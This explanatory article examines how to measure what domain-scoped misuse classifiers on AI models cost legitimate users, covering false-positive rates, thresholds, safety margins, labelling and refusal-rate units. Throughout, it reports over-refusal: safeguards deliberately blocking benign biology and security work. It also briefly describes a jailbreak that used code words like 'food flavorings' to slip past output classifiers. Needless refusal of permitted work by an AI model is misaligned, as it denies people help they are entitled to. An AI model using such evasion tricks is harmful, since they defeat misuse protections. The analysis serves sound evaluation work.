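# Measuring what narrow misuse safeguards cost legitimate users

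## What a domain-scoped safeguard is and how it can cost a legitimate user

A domain-scoped safeguard is a protection on an AI model that acts only on requests in one named field of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. It usually relies on a classifier, a small automated system that scores how likely a request or an answer is to belong to the restricted field. If the score is high enough, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Developers limit the protection to a few fields where the possible harm is extreme, and they want other users to be unaffected. But knowledge of how viruses work is useful for vaccine research as well as weapons, and a classifier scores only the text, not who wrote it or why. It will therefore stop some students, physicians, laboratory scientists and network defenders with legitimate requests.

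The practice in its current form dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. Under the level below, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new level added classifiers that monitor prompts and answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the step as a precaution, because the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter level but could no longer rule it out. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that earlier Claude models already had similar classifiers, which Anthropic says it then improved.

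Google and OpenAI also screen traffic for the highest-risk fields. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the industry body to which all three companies belong, reports that every member firm's safety framework names automated monitoring of inputs and outputs as a technique. The frameworks are commitments and contain little detail about the running systems. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave more detail in January 2026, when they independently published very similar designs for cheap monitors suitable for production. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, listed six Claude models that have classifiers, with separate categories for biology and cybersecurity.

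### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks a model with a safeguard against biological weapons how an influenza virus enters a cell. Any biology textbook has the answer: a protein on the virus binds to a molecule on the cell's surface, the cell takes the virus in, and the two membranes fuse. The safeguard has to distinguish this question from requests by someone who wants to make a virus spread more easily, even though they share much of the same vocabulary.

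A safeguard can block a legitimate user at the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier that is a language model. It receives the whole prompt inside a template that explains the task, and it is trained to output its classification as the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). If this classifier flags the student's question, the student gets no answer.

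If the question passes, an output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it. At every token it estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will turn out harmful. Write s_t for the score after token t, and τ for the threshold, the score above which the classifier acts. The system stops the answer at the first token where s_t > τ, so an answer of T tokens draws a flag exactly when

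max(s_1, …, s_T) > τ.

Harmless text later in the answer cannot lower the running maximum, and each further token is another chance to cross the threshold. Other things equal, a student who asks for a two-page explanation is somewhat more likely to trigger a false alarm than one who asks for two sentences. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier partly on this maximum because a deployed system cannot undo a decision to stop.

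An output classifier that sees only the answer can miss harmful content written in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got the model to write "food flavorings" to mean chemical reagents. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question that prompted it.

Cunningham and colleagues also drew on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer as it processes each token. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it to a probability,

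p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. It can also spike on a single innocent token. To guard against that, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of consecutive tokens during training, so that only a sustained run of high scores counts as harmful.

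In their production design, called a cascade, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The probe might flag the student's question and the classifier then clear it, so the student would get a normal answer. We would therefore learn very little about what users experience from counting the probe's flags, and a published flag rate is meaningful only if the developer states which stage produced it.

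### What the user sees after a flag

If the final score stays below the threshold, the student gets the answer. Above it, the result depends on the product and the field. Anthropic tells developers that a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through, and that they should discard any partial output. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the user or the application must then remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history, because continuing without a reset leads to more refusals.

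An application can avoid the dead end by falling back to a less capable model than the one the user chose. If the flag comes midway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic's system may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model. One flag on the student's virus question can therefore leave the student with a weaker tutor for the rest of the evening's revision, but a tally of flags would count this as a single event.

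Repeated flags can also affect a user's account. The Frontier Model Forum describes monitoring users over time for signs of systematic misuse, and concedes that it is hard to do this without flagging benign research behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak the model (get past its safeguards with specially crafted prompts). One stray flag falls well short of that, but a researcher who rewords the same blocked question ten times may look closer to it, even though the developer guide recommends rewording.

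For a few users a flag may have no effect. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions, subject to continued monitoring.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A classifier can fail by missing a forbidden request or by flagging an allowed one. In the invented counts below, a model receives 100,100 requests in a day, and the safeguard's written rules forbid 100 of them.

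| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by the rules (100) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Allowed by the rules (100,000) | 200 false positives | 99,800 true negatives |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that the classifier flags, which here is 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%. Yet those 200 mistakes make up more than two-thirds of the 290 flags in the same table. Forbidden requests are so rare that even a small error rate on benign requests produces more mistaken flags than correct ones.

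The student's question belongs in the lower row because the rules allow textbook biology. A request's row depends on the rules, not on whether the asker is innocent. As a safety margin, a developer may also deliberately block some requests that are probably benign.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a higher threshold, the classifier in the example might catch only 70 of the forbidden requests and flag 50 benign ones, while at a lower threshold it might catch 97 and flag 1,000. No threshold separates the two groups cleanly because their scores overlap, since a careful, benign question about viral entry can look much like a disguised forbidden one.

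Developers have faced this trade-off in practice. An early prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, whereas a later version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The threshold explains only part of the difference, because the researchers also changed the rules and the training data. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company aimed for a lower false-positive rate in its deployment candidates than in a classifier it had opened to public attack, and that it used smaller classifiers in production. The report acknowledges that the deployed system might be less robust as a result.

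Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their chemical-weapons safeguard by trying many combinations for the input and output classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the limits were a 0.5% increase for multi-turn queries and a 5% rate for single-turn ones. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the limit was a 5% increase. These limits cover only those two datasets, so the system could meet all three and still wrongly flag working chemists much more often.

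A better classifier can reduce both errors at once. In the same researchers' tests, larger classifiers and those trained on more data generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. When a developer announces fewer false positives, the drop may come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold that also lets more attacks through.

### Training a classifier from written rules

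Anthropic sets out the rules for these classifiers in what it calls a constitution, a list in ordinary language of content the system should allow and content it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then writes thousands of prompts and answers across the listed categories. The researchers add versions that are translated, paraphrased or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, along with harmless queries from outside contractors, and train the classifier to distinguish allowed content from blocked content. The constitution for Claude Opus 4 also had a middle category for uses that may be permissible but relate to the threat.

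Sharma and colleagues call the list of allowed content essential for limiting excessive refusals, and they expanded it substantially, among other changes, after the prototype. But the classifier learns from examples of the rules and does not check requests against the rules themselves. It may therefore flag legitimate work that the examples cover thinly, such as an unusual laboratory method, even though the constitution plainly permits it. Wording can matter as well as subject. The researchers also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication, so it might flag a harmless puzzle written in cipher.

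### Classifier blocks and trained refusals

A guarded model can also refuse the student's request without any classifier. Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and it may also decline a harmless one that resembles them. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes model-level techniques, which change the model's parameters, from system-level ones, which filter inputs and outputs. Developers use both because trained refusal is easy to bypass. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a Claude model with only its trained refusals blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts, while the same model with classifiers blocked over 95%.

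A classifier block and a refusal by the model may look identical to the student, but they differ in the data. Anthropic explains that on its developer interface, a classifier refusal carries a machine-readable label, usually with the policy category that triggered it, whereas a refusal by the model is ordinary text. Both arrive as successful responses, so a developer who watches only error rates will miss them. Counting labels will detect classifier blocks but not trained refusals. Someone who reads the answers and marks each as helpful or not will catch both, but may attribute the model's refusals to the classifier.

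Classifier blocks and trained refusals also overlap. If the model would have declined the student's question anyway, the classifier made no difference to the student. To find what the classifier adds, a tester has to run the same requests with it on and off and compare the refusals. Testers must therefore state whether they are counting classifier blocks, trained refusals, or the increase in all refusals when the classifier is on.

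### Four costs

That increase in refusals is the measure developers most often publish, as a share of all traffic, which doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 benign requests in the table came from virologists, and that they received 150 of the 200 false positives. Their rate would be 15%, against roughly 0.05% for everyone else, and the published average would still be 0.2%. There is reason to expect some concentration of this kind, because Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

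The loss per block varies just as widely. The student can open a textbook and lose a minute, but a network defender who is blocked in the middle of an intrusion may have no substitute at hand. A fallback model might serve one of them well and the other badly. The classifiers also add processing, or compute, to every request they screen, including requests from users who never see a refusal.

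## Deciding which blocked requests count as a cost

A bank hires a security consultant to attack its network and report the weak points. The consultant asks a model to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and the safeguard blocks the request. The consultant has lost help with lawful work. But the developer built the safeguard's classifier to stop requests for exploits, so the block was not a classification error. Anyone measuring the cost of the safeguard first has to decide whether to count this block. Two careful testers who decide differently can get totals that differ by a factor of two from the same log of flags.

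### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic described the four categories it uses to sort requests for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it had released the month before. The middle two categories contain dual-use requests, whose answers can help an attacker as well as a legitimate user.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, tampering with logs | Block |
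| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (a trial attack on a system), exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Even the prohibited category contains some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that defenders regularly practise evading detection software, but it blocks such requests because the potential harm is high and real attackers often use the same techniques. The high-risk dual-use category covers much of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic says the legitimate cases there differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

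Finding a software flaw is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. The same request can therefore become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, so testers should record the date of each label.

### The safety margin

The large fraction of blocked low-risk requests comes from a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through and makes weak jailbreaks less useful, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway. It also causes refusals of reasonable requests, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any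 earlier launch.

The biology classifiers follow the same plan. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model blocks harmful and dual-use content, plus a margin of content that is very probably benign. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design count as dual-use and go to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

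Blocks on benign requests in the margin are deliberate, but Anthropic calls them false positives. That seems right, because the company would prefer to allow these requests and a more accurate classifier could let them through. Blocks on low-risk dual-use requests are harder to classify, because Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests and block many others, and outsiders can't tell from its published list which are which.

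### A narrow and a broad account

On a narrow account, a blocked request counts as a cost only if the developer's rules allow the request. On a broad account, every legitimate request that the safeguard blocks counts, including dual-use work that the rules prohibit, such as an authorised penetration test or a virologist's experiment.

In an invented example, a safeguard flags 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, 500 are legitimate dual-use requests and 400 are benign. The narrow account gives 400 losses and the broad account gives 900. If 150 of the dual-use requests were low-risk, a tester could defend any narrow total between 400 and 550, depending on how many of those 150 the rules were meant to allow. To get a rate, the tester has to divide the narrow total by all requests the rules were meant to allow, and the broad total by all legitimate requests.

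Developers have good reason to prefer the narrow account. Blocking exploit development is a decision about risk, and counting it as an error would lead engineers to fix a classifier that worked as intended. More training data would not help the consultant at the bank, but verifying who the consultant is might. For this reason, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reduces blocking for vetted security professionals.

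Anthropic also defends its broad biology block by pointing out that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Compared with no release, a virologist who gets an answer from Opus 5 has lost nothing. I don't think this comparison can support the narrow account, because it would also imply that a student whose homework question is blocked has lost nothing, and Anthropic counts that block as a false positive.

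A block stops the researcher's work whether it was a policy or a mistake. The narrow count also depends on rules that the developer writes. If a developer moved log analysis from benign to high-risk dual use, the count would fall even though users still got the same refusals. Anthropic's July list includes reverse engineering of malware under benign use, but according to its October help page, the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for users outside the verification programme. Those blocks drop out of the narrow count if the rules changed in between, but stay in if the safety margin is catching allowed work.

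The broad account requires someone to establish that a request was legitimate. The example above stipulates that the 500 dual-use requests are legitimate, but in a real log an unknown number of the dual-use requests would come from attackers. The broad total also leaves out any attacks that the same blocks prevented, so the 900 losses alone are not a reason to loosen the policy.

The narrow count is therefore better for testing a classifier, and the broad count for estimating what legitimate users lose. If testers publish the flags by category, readers can calculate both.

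### How far the choice can move a result

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit. It includes three requests for each of 430 tasks based on known software flaws: to find and explain the flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an exploit. Security experts scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a working attack. A 1 might be code that only crashes a program, and a 4 might be code that someone could misuse with almost no changes.

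The tester then picks the highest score a model should help with. Explanations always count as safe and exploits as risky. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or more often the provider's filter around it, refused five of the explanations and every proof of concept and exploit. The published counts give these rates of wrongful refusal:

| Highest score the tester allows | Requests that deserve an answer | Refused | Wrongful refusal rate |
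|---|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 529 | 104 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 587 | 162 | 27.6% |
| 3 | 667 | 242 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 860 | 435 | 50.6% |

The refusals are the same in every row. Saebo and colleagues use a limit of 2 for their main results because a proof of concept that scored 3 or 4 made it much easier for the AI agents in their tests to produce a working exploit. This is evidence about risk, so a developer with a different tolerance for risk could reasonably choose another row.

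In biology, whether a refusal counts as a cost can depend on who is asking. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 prompts into three groups, with 249 on the narrowest and most dangerous topics, 149 on dual-use research and 144 on related biology that a model should always answer. It recommends that models refuse the dual-use prompts for general users and answer them for verified researchers, so refusing one of these prompts counts as a cost only when the user is verified.

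### What the labellers should see

Both accounts require people to read and label flagged requests. It helps to record separately which category of the developer's rules each request belongs to and whether the person had a legitimate purpose. The narrow account uses only the category.

Labellers should normally ignore the user's stated purpose when they assign the category, because an attacker can state the same purpose as easily as a legitimate user can. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows two requests for identical actions that differ only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues had their experts label only the technical substance, and Saebo and colleagues likewise told labellers to disregard phrases such as "for research" or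 "authorized".

The technical content of a request often fits both an innocent and a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about either step could come from someone developing a medicine or someone planning to cause harm. An attacker can also split a task into many small requests, each of which looks harmless to a labeller who sees it alone.

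Evidence of a legitimate purpose therefore has to come from outside the request, for instance from the rest of the conversation, a verified account, or a tester whose job is known. When there is none, Linder and colleagues suggest estimating how often legitimate users make requests of that kind, as a partial substitute. This can help estimate how many of 500 flagged dual-use requests were legitimate, but it can't establish whether any particular one was.

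### Who should label

Labellers need to know the field well enough to tell a standard method from a dangerous variation. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the BioTIER prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and be approved by consensus. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) used four computer science undergraduates to check sets of benign, dual-use and malicious prompts on the same topic. Students can probably judge whether a prompt sounds natural and has a plausible innocent use, but I would not rely on them to classify a virology protocol.

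A tester can avoid case-by-case judgement by using fixed rules. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses public databases to assign risk levels to protein-design prompts. For example, a human protein with no biosecurity annotation counts as benign, while a protein from an organism on the US government's list of dangerous agents counts as dual-use. Anyone who applies the same rules will get the same labels. However, the labels depend on the target, not the user's purpose, so designing a protein that binds to a listed toxin counts as dual-use even if the aim is an antidote.

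A language model can grade far more flags than experts can read, but relying on it entirely risks undercounting false positives. The risk is greatest when the grader was trained on the same rules as the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags permitted work that its training examples barely covered, a grader trained on similar examples may also label that work as part of the restricted field, which leaves the false positive out of the count. If such a grader repeated the classifier's mistake on 300 of the 400 benign flags in the example above, it would report 100 losses on the narrow account instead of 400.

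Weidener and colleagues guarded against a related problem by using no judging model from the same organisation as a model under test. This is a sensible minimum, but models from different companies may still have learned to be similarly cautious. Their judges also had an easier task, which was to classify responses rather than decide whether requests were legitimate. Even an optional second opinion from a model can influence human labellers. Saebo and colleagues offered one on demand and logged whether each labeller had viewed it before submitting a score.

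### How often experts agree

Saebo and colleagues also report how often their three experts agreed on the proof-of-concept requests. Two experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time. They agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time, so they disagreed about whether a refusal would be a mistake in roughly one comparison in six. If they had guessed safe or risky at random, in the same proportions as the final labels, they would have agreed about 54% of the time.

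A common way to correct for such lucky matches is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed among labellers and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For the four-point scores alpha was 0.615, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.560 to 0.665. Weidener and colleagues cite 0.667 as the recommended minimum for even tentative conclusions, and their own judging models reached an average of 0.887 on the easier task of classifying responses. The experts' figure comes from requests in the disputed middle, and agreement over ordinary traffic, most of it plainly harmless, would presumably be higher.

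Dual-use biology appears no easier to judge. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real student projects each. On some projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five possible values. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be of dual-use concern ranged from 3% to 100%, and varied more than the students' estimates. The experts had several pages of background on each project, far more than a labeller gets from a single prompt. The researchers had picked projects that merited review, and the reviewers worked alone, which may have widened the spread.

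A tester should keep every individual label as well as the final verdict. The tester can then publish a range for the number of legitimate requests lost. The low end counts the flagged requests that every labeller called legitimate, and the high end counts those that at least one did. Disputed cases may also show that a rule is badly drawn, and Linder and colleagues used theirs to redraw their categories. Saebo and colleagues let experts answer "uncertain", took the majority score, and used a rounded average where there was no majority. They stored each revision as a new record, which preserved the earlier judgement.

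## Measuring added refusals on all traffic

Counting mistaken blocks with labelled data takes experts and time. An average over all traffic takes less work because it needs no labels. A tester takes a sample of real requests, counts how many the guarded system refuses, and subtracts the refusals the model would have made without the safeguard. Anthropic reported a rise of 0.38 percentage points in 2025 and a rate of 0.05% in January 2026, and it presents the second as a large improvement. But the two figures are based on counts of different things, divided by different totals, so the real improvement is probably much smaller.

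### The 0.38-point rise

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from users on the free and Pro plans. They compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without input and output classifiers for chemical weapons. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in 5,000. The other safeguards they tried, which used a general-purpose model with written instructions as the classifier, all added more refusals.

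The figure applies only to chemical weapons and to one list of rules. The early prototype, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. With the improved method, the refusal rate for that wider list fell to about 1.74%, more than four times the chemical-weapons figure. The comparison is rough, because the 1.74% may include refusals the model would have made without any classifier.

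Anthropic's 2025 summary adds that the 0.38-point rise was not statistically significant. In other words, chance differences between samples could have produced a gap of that size even if the classifiers added no refusals at all. The paper draws the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, as error bars and prints no numbers for them. It does give the method, which starts from the standard error of a proportion,

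SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the refusal rate and n the number of conversations. The interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of p.

To see how 19 extra refusals could fail to reach significance, take an invented baseline in which the unguarded model refused 50 of the conversations, or 1%. The guarded system would then have refused 69, or 1.38%. If an analyst treats the two rates as coming from separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 points, and the interval for the rise runs from −0.05 to 0.81 points. The rise is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 0.8, so the data are compatible with a rise twice as large as the one reported.

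However, treating the samples as separate discards information if both systems faced the same 5,000 conversations. A classifier can only block answers, so if the researchers ran it over answers the model had already given, 19 conversations went from answered to refused and none went the other way. A standard interval for 19 events in 5,000 (Wilson's, which behaves well for small counts) runs from 0.24% to 0.59%. In that case the rise was real, and the test that treated the samples as separate had too little power to detect it. If the model instead wrote new answers for each system, randomness in its answers would have switched some conversations from answered to refused and others from refused to answered, and the result from treating the samples as separate could be correct.

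Anthropic's January 2026 announcement of the successor, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the same result as a 0.38% increase in refusals on harmless queries. It leaves out the remark about significance and adds the word "harmless", although the paper describes a random sample and mentions no step that removed harmful conversations. It also leaves out the word "absolute", which is in the paper's abstract, so a reader could take 0.38% as a relative increase. From a base of 1%, a relative increase would mean one extra refusal in about 26,000 conversations instead of one in 263.

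### The 0.05% rate

Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor in a shadow deployment. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded its decisions without acting on them. The first-stage probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Out of 100,000 queries, 5,500 would reach the second stage and 50 would be refused, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

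A shadow deployment is a good way to measure a safeguard before launch, because no user loses an answer and the sample can be very large. However, it does not reproduce what users do after a block. A blocked user may reword the question and be flagged again, or may give up. Flags can also depend on earlier turns. The template that Sharma and colleagues published for their input classifier tests whether any turn so far requests or provides dangerous information, so one suspicious turn can make the classifier flag every later query in the conversation. In a shadow deployment, the user continues and the flags accumulate, while in live use the first flag would have stopped the exchange. The shadow rate may therefore be higher or lower than the live rate.

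Anthropic calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older two-classifier design and measured refusals on production traffic for it and two intermediate systems, which allows a fairer comparison.

| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 2025 | 0.38 points | Rise in refusals over the unguarded model, per conversation |
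| Original design, rebuilt | 0.073% | Share of queries refused |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | Share of queries refused |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | Share of queries refused |
| Production system | 0.050% | Share of queries refused |

Measured the same way, the older design refused 730 queries in a million and the production system 500, a drop of about a third. But the refusal rate did not fall at each step, which the comparison with 0.38% doesn't show. The production system refuses more than either intermediate system, and about 39% more than the two-stage cascade it replaced. Anthropic had reasons to accept this, since the production system needs far less computing and the people paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the cascade.

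The rebuilt design's rate was 0.073%, counted by query, while the original's was 0.38 points, counted by conversation. This change of unit could account for nearly the whole gap. If a typical conversation holds five queries and each has a 0.073% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in the conversation is about 0.36%. The researchers also set the rebuilt version's thresholds under a stricter limit on refusals, which probably explains some of the gap, and used different classifiers, which could have contributed. The rebuilt version covered all four kinds of weapon, which should have raised its rate.

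Even the four lower rows are not a controlled comparison. According to the paper's appendix, each rate comes from the first week after that system went live, so the rates cover different weeks. In the attack tests, the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Sonnet 4.5. If production used the same pairings, each system also served different users with different questions. Differences in traffic alone could explain a gap as small as the one between 0.038% and 0.036%.

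### Calibration on WildChat

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their rebuilt and exchange systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, which Sharma and colleagues had also used. To set such a threshold, a tester runs the classifier over, for example, 100,000 of the conversations, ranks them by the highest score each one reached, and puts the threshold just below the hundredth score, so that 100 conversations lie above it. With 10,000 conversations, only ten would lie above the threshold, and a few unusual ones could shift it a good deal.

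With refusals fixed at 0.1%, researchers can compare classifiers fairly by how many attacks each one lets through. For the two-stage cascade, they calibrated the second stage on its own to 0.1%. The first stage can only reduce the number of conversations that reach the second, so the whole cascade should refuse no more than 0.1%.

The researchers thus chose the 0.1% rate as a setting, so a developer who quotes it as a result is not reporting a measurement. It also doesn't predict the rate on a company's own traffic. The rebuilt older design and the exchange classifier were both set to 0.1% on WildChat, but the first refused 0.073% of production queries and the second 0.038%. Production traffic has a different mix of subjects, and it includes long documents and code that may be rare in a public chat collection. WildChat is still useful to outsiders because it is public. If two companies each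 reported a rate on it, readers would at least know that the prompts were the same.

### Harmful queries in the count

The production rates count every query the system refused, including any from people who wanted help with a weapon. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused.

The mislabelling probably makes the safeguard look worse than it is. Suppose the classifier refuses 500 of a million queries, or 0.05%. If 100 of those were forbidden requests, it wrongly refused 400 harmless queries, or 0.04%. If 250 were forbidden, the rate on harmless queries would be 0.025%. Harmful queries are too rare to change the denominator much, but they may make up a large share of the refusals. The model would also have declined some of the flagged harmless queries without the classifier. The share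 of all queries flagged is therefore roughly an upper bound on the rate of harmless refusals that the classifier adds. Measuring how far the true rate falls below that bound requires labels, which a count over all traffic doesn't have.

A ceiling of 0.05% on added refusals is evidence that most users will never notice the safeguard, but it can't show that the classifier is accurate. A system that refuses 500 queries in a million has the same refusal rate whether all 500 were harmless or all came from would-be poisoners.

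### Queries, conversations, sessions and users

The same flags give very different percentages depending on the unit. If each exchange in a session has the same chance p of a flag, independently of the others, then the share of sessions with at least one flag is

S = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where k is the number of exchanges in a session. To go the other way,

p = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/k).

If 1,000 people each have 20 sessions a month with ten exchanges per session, they produce 200,000 exchanges. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, they get 100 flags. About 0.5% of their sessions contain a flag and, if the flags are distributed at random, about 9.5% of the people get at least one during the month. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three percentages. If ten people instead get ten flags each, only 1% of users are blocked, but each of them is blocked every two or three days.

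When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported how often the safeguards trigger per session. It wrote that they trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions, and that its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. Anthropic published these figures on launch day, so the early data must come from use before the general release, and the public may have asked for different things.

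The post does not define a session, so converting sessions to exchanges requires assuming a length. The table is based on the full 5% and on the assumption that flags are independent.

| Exchanges per session | Share of exchanges flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 50 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

If flags are independent and each session has ten exchanges, at most about 0.5% of exchanges are flagged. That is ten times the rate for Sonnet 4.5, although Fable's safeguards are also far broader. Assuming independence favors a low estimate, because a session counts once however many flags it contains. If each affected session of ten exchanges contained four flags, the same 5% of sessions would mean 2% of exchanges. After one flag, later turns may also go straight to the weaker fallback model, so it could answer a larger share of exchanges than the share flagged.

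Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* attributes a much lower figure to Anthropic, a fallback on about 0.05% of queries. Both figures can be true if sessions are very long or if the true share of sessions with a flag was far below 5%. If the share is close to 5%, 100 sessions contain at least five flags. For five flags to make up 0.05% of queries, the 100 sessions must contain 10,000 queries, an average of 100 each. The average must be higher still if some sessions contain several flags. Ordinary chats would not reach 100 queries, but long programming sessions, in which a model works through a task in many small steps, might if every step counts as a query. If sessions averaged ten queries instead, the share with a flag could be, for instance, 0.5%.

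The article's 0.05% figure comes from another report, and Anthropic's launch post doesn't give a share of queries. The figure is also the published rate for the weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5, so someone may have copied it from there. Until Anthropic confirms it for Fable 5, the session figure is safer to use.

The session figure combines several safeguards. The launch post lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing model. The average therefore includes flags unrelated to weapons or attacks. It also doesn't show how heavily the safeguards affected any one field. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

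A fourth safeguard is meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models. Anthropic estimated the safeguard's effect in a different unit. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the original estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At first, the safeguard altered the model's answers without telling the user. It now triggers a fallback like the others, according to the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model.

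This estimate is more useful than an average alone because it also gives the share of organisations affected. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, they would produce at most 0.1% of the total, and the safeguard would touch at least 30% of what they sent. If they sent ten times as much, it would touch at least 3%, which is still a hundred times the rate across all traffic.

### Rates from other developers

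All the production rates above come from one company measuring its own systems. OpenAI also screens in stages. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, describe a fast first classifier that only decides whether content is related to biology, followed by a check that uses more compute. The first classifier would probably flag ordinary homework about cells. Its flag rate would mostly reflect how many people ask about biology, so Anthropic's 0.05% is comparable with the share of queries refused after the last check.

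A fair comparison would also need to account for which fields the classifiers cover, what unit the rate is measured in, and what happens to flagged queries. A company that sends flagged queries to a slightly weaker model can accept a higher flag rate than one that returns nothing. A company with many professional scientists among its customers will also record more flags than one whose users mostly want help with letters, even if both run identical classifiers.

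Outsiders have no access to production traffic, but they can measure refusals on their own prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. This does not contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5%, because benchmark tasks differ from user sessions. A set of hard technical problems probably contains more biology and security than everyday use does.

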